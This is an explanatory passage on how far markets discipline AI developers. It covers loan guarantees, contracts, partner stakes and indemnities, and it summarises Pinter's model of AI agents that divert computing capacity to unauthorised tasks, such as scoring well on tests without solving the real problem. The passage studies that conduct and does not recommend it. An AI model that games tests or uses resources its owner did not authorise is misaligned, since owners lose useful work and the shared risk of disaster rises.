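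A loan guarantee would weaken discipline by reducing the interest a developer saves by being less likely to default. Suppose the safe interest rate is 4% and lenders would recover 40% of their money if a developer defaulted. A developer with a 5% yearly chance of default would have to pay about 7.4%, and one with a 2% chance about 5.3%. On $10 billion of debt, the developer with the lower default risk would save about $206 million a year. If the state guaranteed the loans in full and for free, both would pay 4% and the saving would disappear. As with bank bondholders, though, the lost discipline would mainly concern the risk of bankruptcy.

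A government contract legally obliges the government to pay for a service, but not to rescue the supplier if it fails. In July 2025 the American military awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which is little compared with what these companies spend on computing. A 1958 law lets some agencies promise to cover contractors' liability for unusually hazardous work. Such a promise would be a real guarantee, but a contractor has to obtain it specifically.

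Investors may still think the government would not let a strategically important developer fail. In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, so it is plausible that it would support a struggling technology company. But strategic importance can also hurt a developer. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which made the company more vulnerable even though the government had been its customer.

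Large partners might provide more money before the state did. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft owned about 27% of the company. Microsoft would lose a great deal if OpenAI failed, so lenders might expect it to help. But a shareholder normally has no duty to pay a company's debts. In the invented case above, an investor with 27% of the developer would lose at most $405 billion, however large the harm. A partner with such a large stake may also monitor the developer closely, which would strengthen discipline.

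Under a customer indemnity, the developer takes on a loss instead of passing it to someone else. In 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to defend some business customers against copyright claims over what their models produced. Such promises usually have conditions and cover only particular kinds of claim.

Suppose a careless developer's model would cost a customer an average of $1 million a year in copyright claims, while a careful developer's would lead to none. Without indemnities, the customer would pay up to $1 million a year more for the careful developer's model. If both developers offer full indemnities, the customer no longer has this reason to prefer the careful one, but the careless developer has to pay the $1 million. An indemnity therefore weakens pressure from customers without necessarily weakening the developer's incentive to be careful.

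Indemnities work only while the developer can pay. After a $10 trillion accident, customers with indemnities would have to compete with everyone else who had a claim against a $1.5 trillion company. Indemnities are therefore most useful for frequent, moderate losses, which customers would probably have noticed anyway.

### Prices that discipline AI agents

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) uses "discipline" to mean prices restraining AI agents that work for a company, rather than investors restraining an AI developer. But its model shows why investors might underprice a shared danger even without bailouts or limited liability.

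Each company in the model owns a quantity A of computing capacity and hands it to an AI agent. The agent uses some of it for the company's work and diverts an amount b to a task the owner didn't authorise, such as getting a good score on a test without solving the real problem. It chooses b to maximise

J = m(X) × Π(A − b) + f(b)

Π is the company's profit from useful work, and f(b) is the agent's reward from the unauthorised task. X is the total that all agents divert. A higher X makes a shared disaster more likely, which lowers m(X), the part of profits that people can expect to keep.

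When agents divert more, companies have less useful AI to combine with human work, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each extra unit of useful AI more profitable. Because each agent values profit as well as its test score, it then has a reason to divert less. Pinter calls this price discipline.

A disaster would destroy profits but not the agent's reward for its test score. If the agent expects a disaster, it expects less reward from useful work and diverts more effort away from it, which makes the disaster more likely.

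One of Pinter's numerical examples has three possible outcomes, in which agents divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity. The chance of disaster is about 14% in the first and almost 99% in the last. The economy could end up in either, depending on what agents expect others to do.

The result most relevant to investors is that owners consider the losses they would suffer in a disaster when deciding how much AI capacity to buy, but take the probability of disaster as given. They ignore how their own purchase affects everyone's risk because each company is a tiny part of the economy.

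Suppose 1,000 companies would split a $10 trillion loss equally if a disaster occurred, and each could add capacity that raised the chance of disaster by 0.001 percentage points. Each expansion would add $100 million to the total expected loss, but only $100,000 to the expanding company's share. A company that expected to earn $1 million from expanding would therefore go ahead. If all 1,000 did so, together they would earn $1 billion and add $100 billion to the expected loss.

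In Pinter's one-sector economy, a small coordinated cut in AI capacity would make people better off under certain conditions. This supports a collective slowdown more than a pause by one company. But the result does not always hold. In an example with two sectors, more AI capacity in one sector raises prices in the other enough to reduce total diversion, and the market invests too little.

The assumptions also leave out much of what matters for AI developers. The companies in Pinter's model are identical and very small, whereas a leading developer is large enough to affect the common risk and may know it. The model's owners can't control how their agents use the capacity, but they do understand what the agents want, which real owners may not. In the basic model, the company that owns the AI also uses it, so no customer chooses between careful and careless suppliers. A pause in that model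 also reveals nothing about a developer's character.

Price discipline depends on the agent caring about profit, because an agent that cared only about its test score would have no reason to respond to wages. Pinter asked leading language models for plausible values for the economic model's parameters, and their central answers implied a single outcome with fairly little diversion. He treats this as exploratory, and it is weak evidence because the answers were guesses about the behaviour of systems like the language models themselves.
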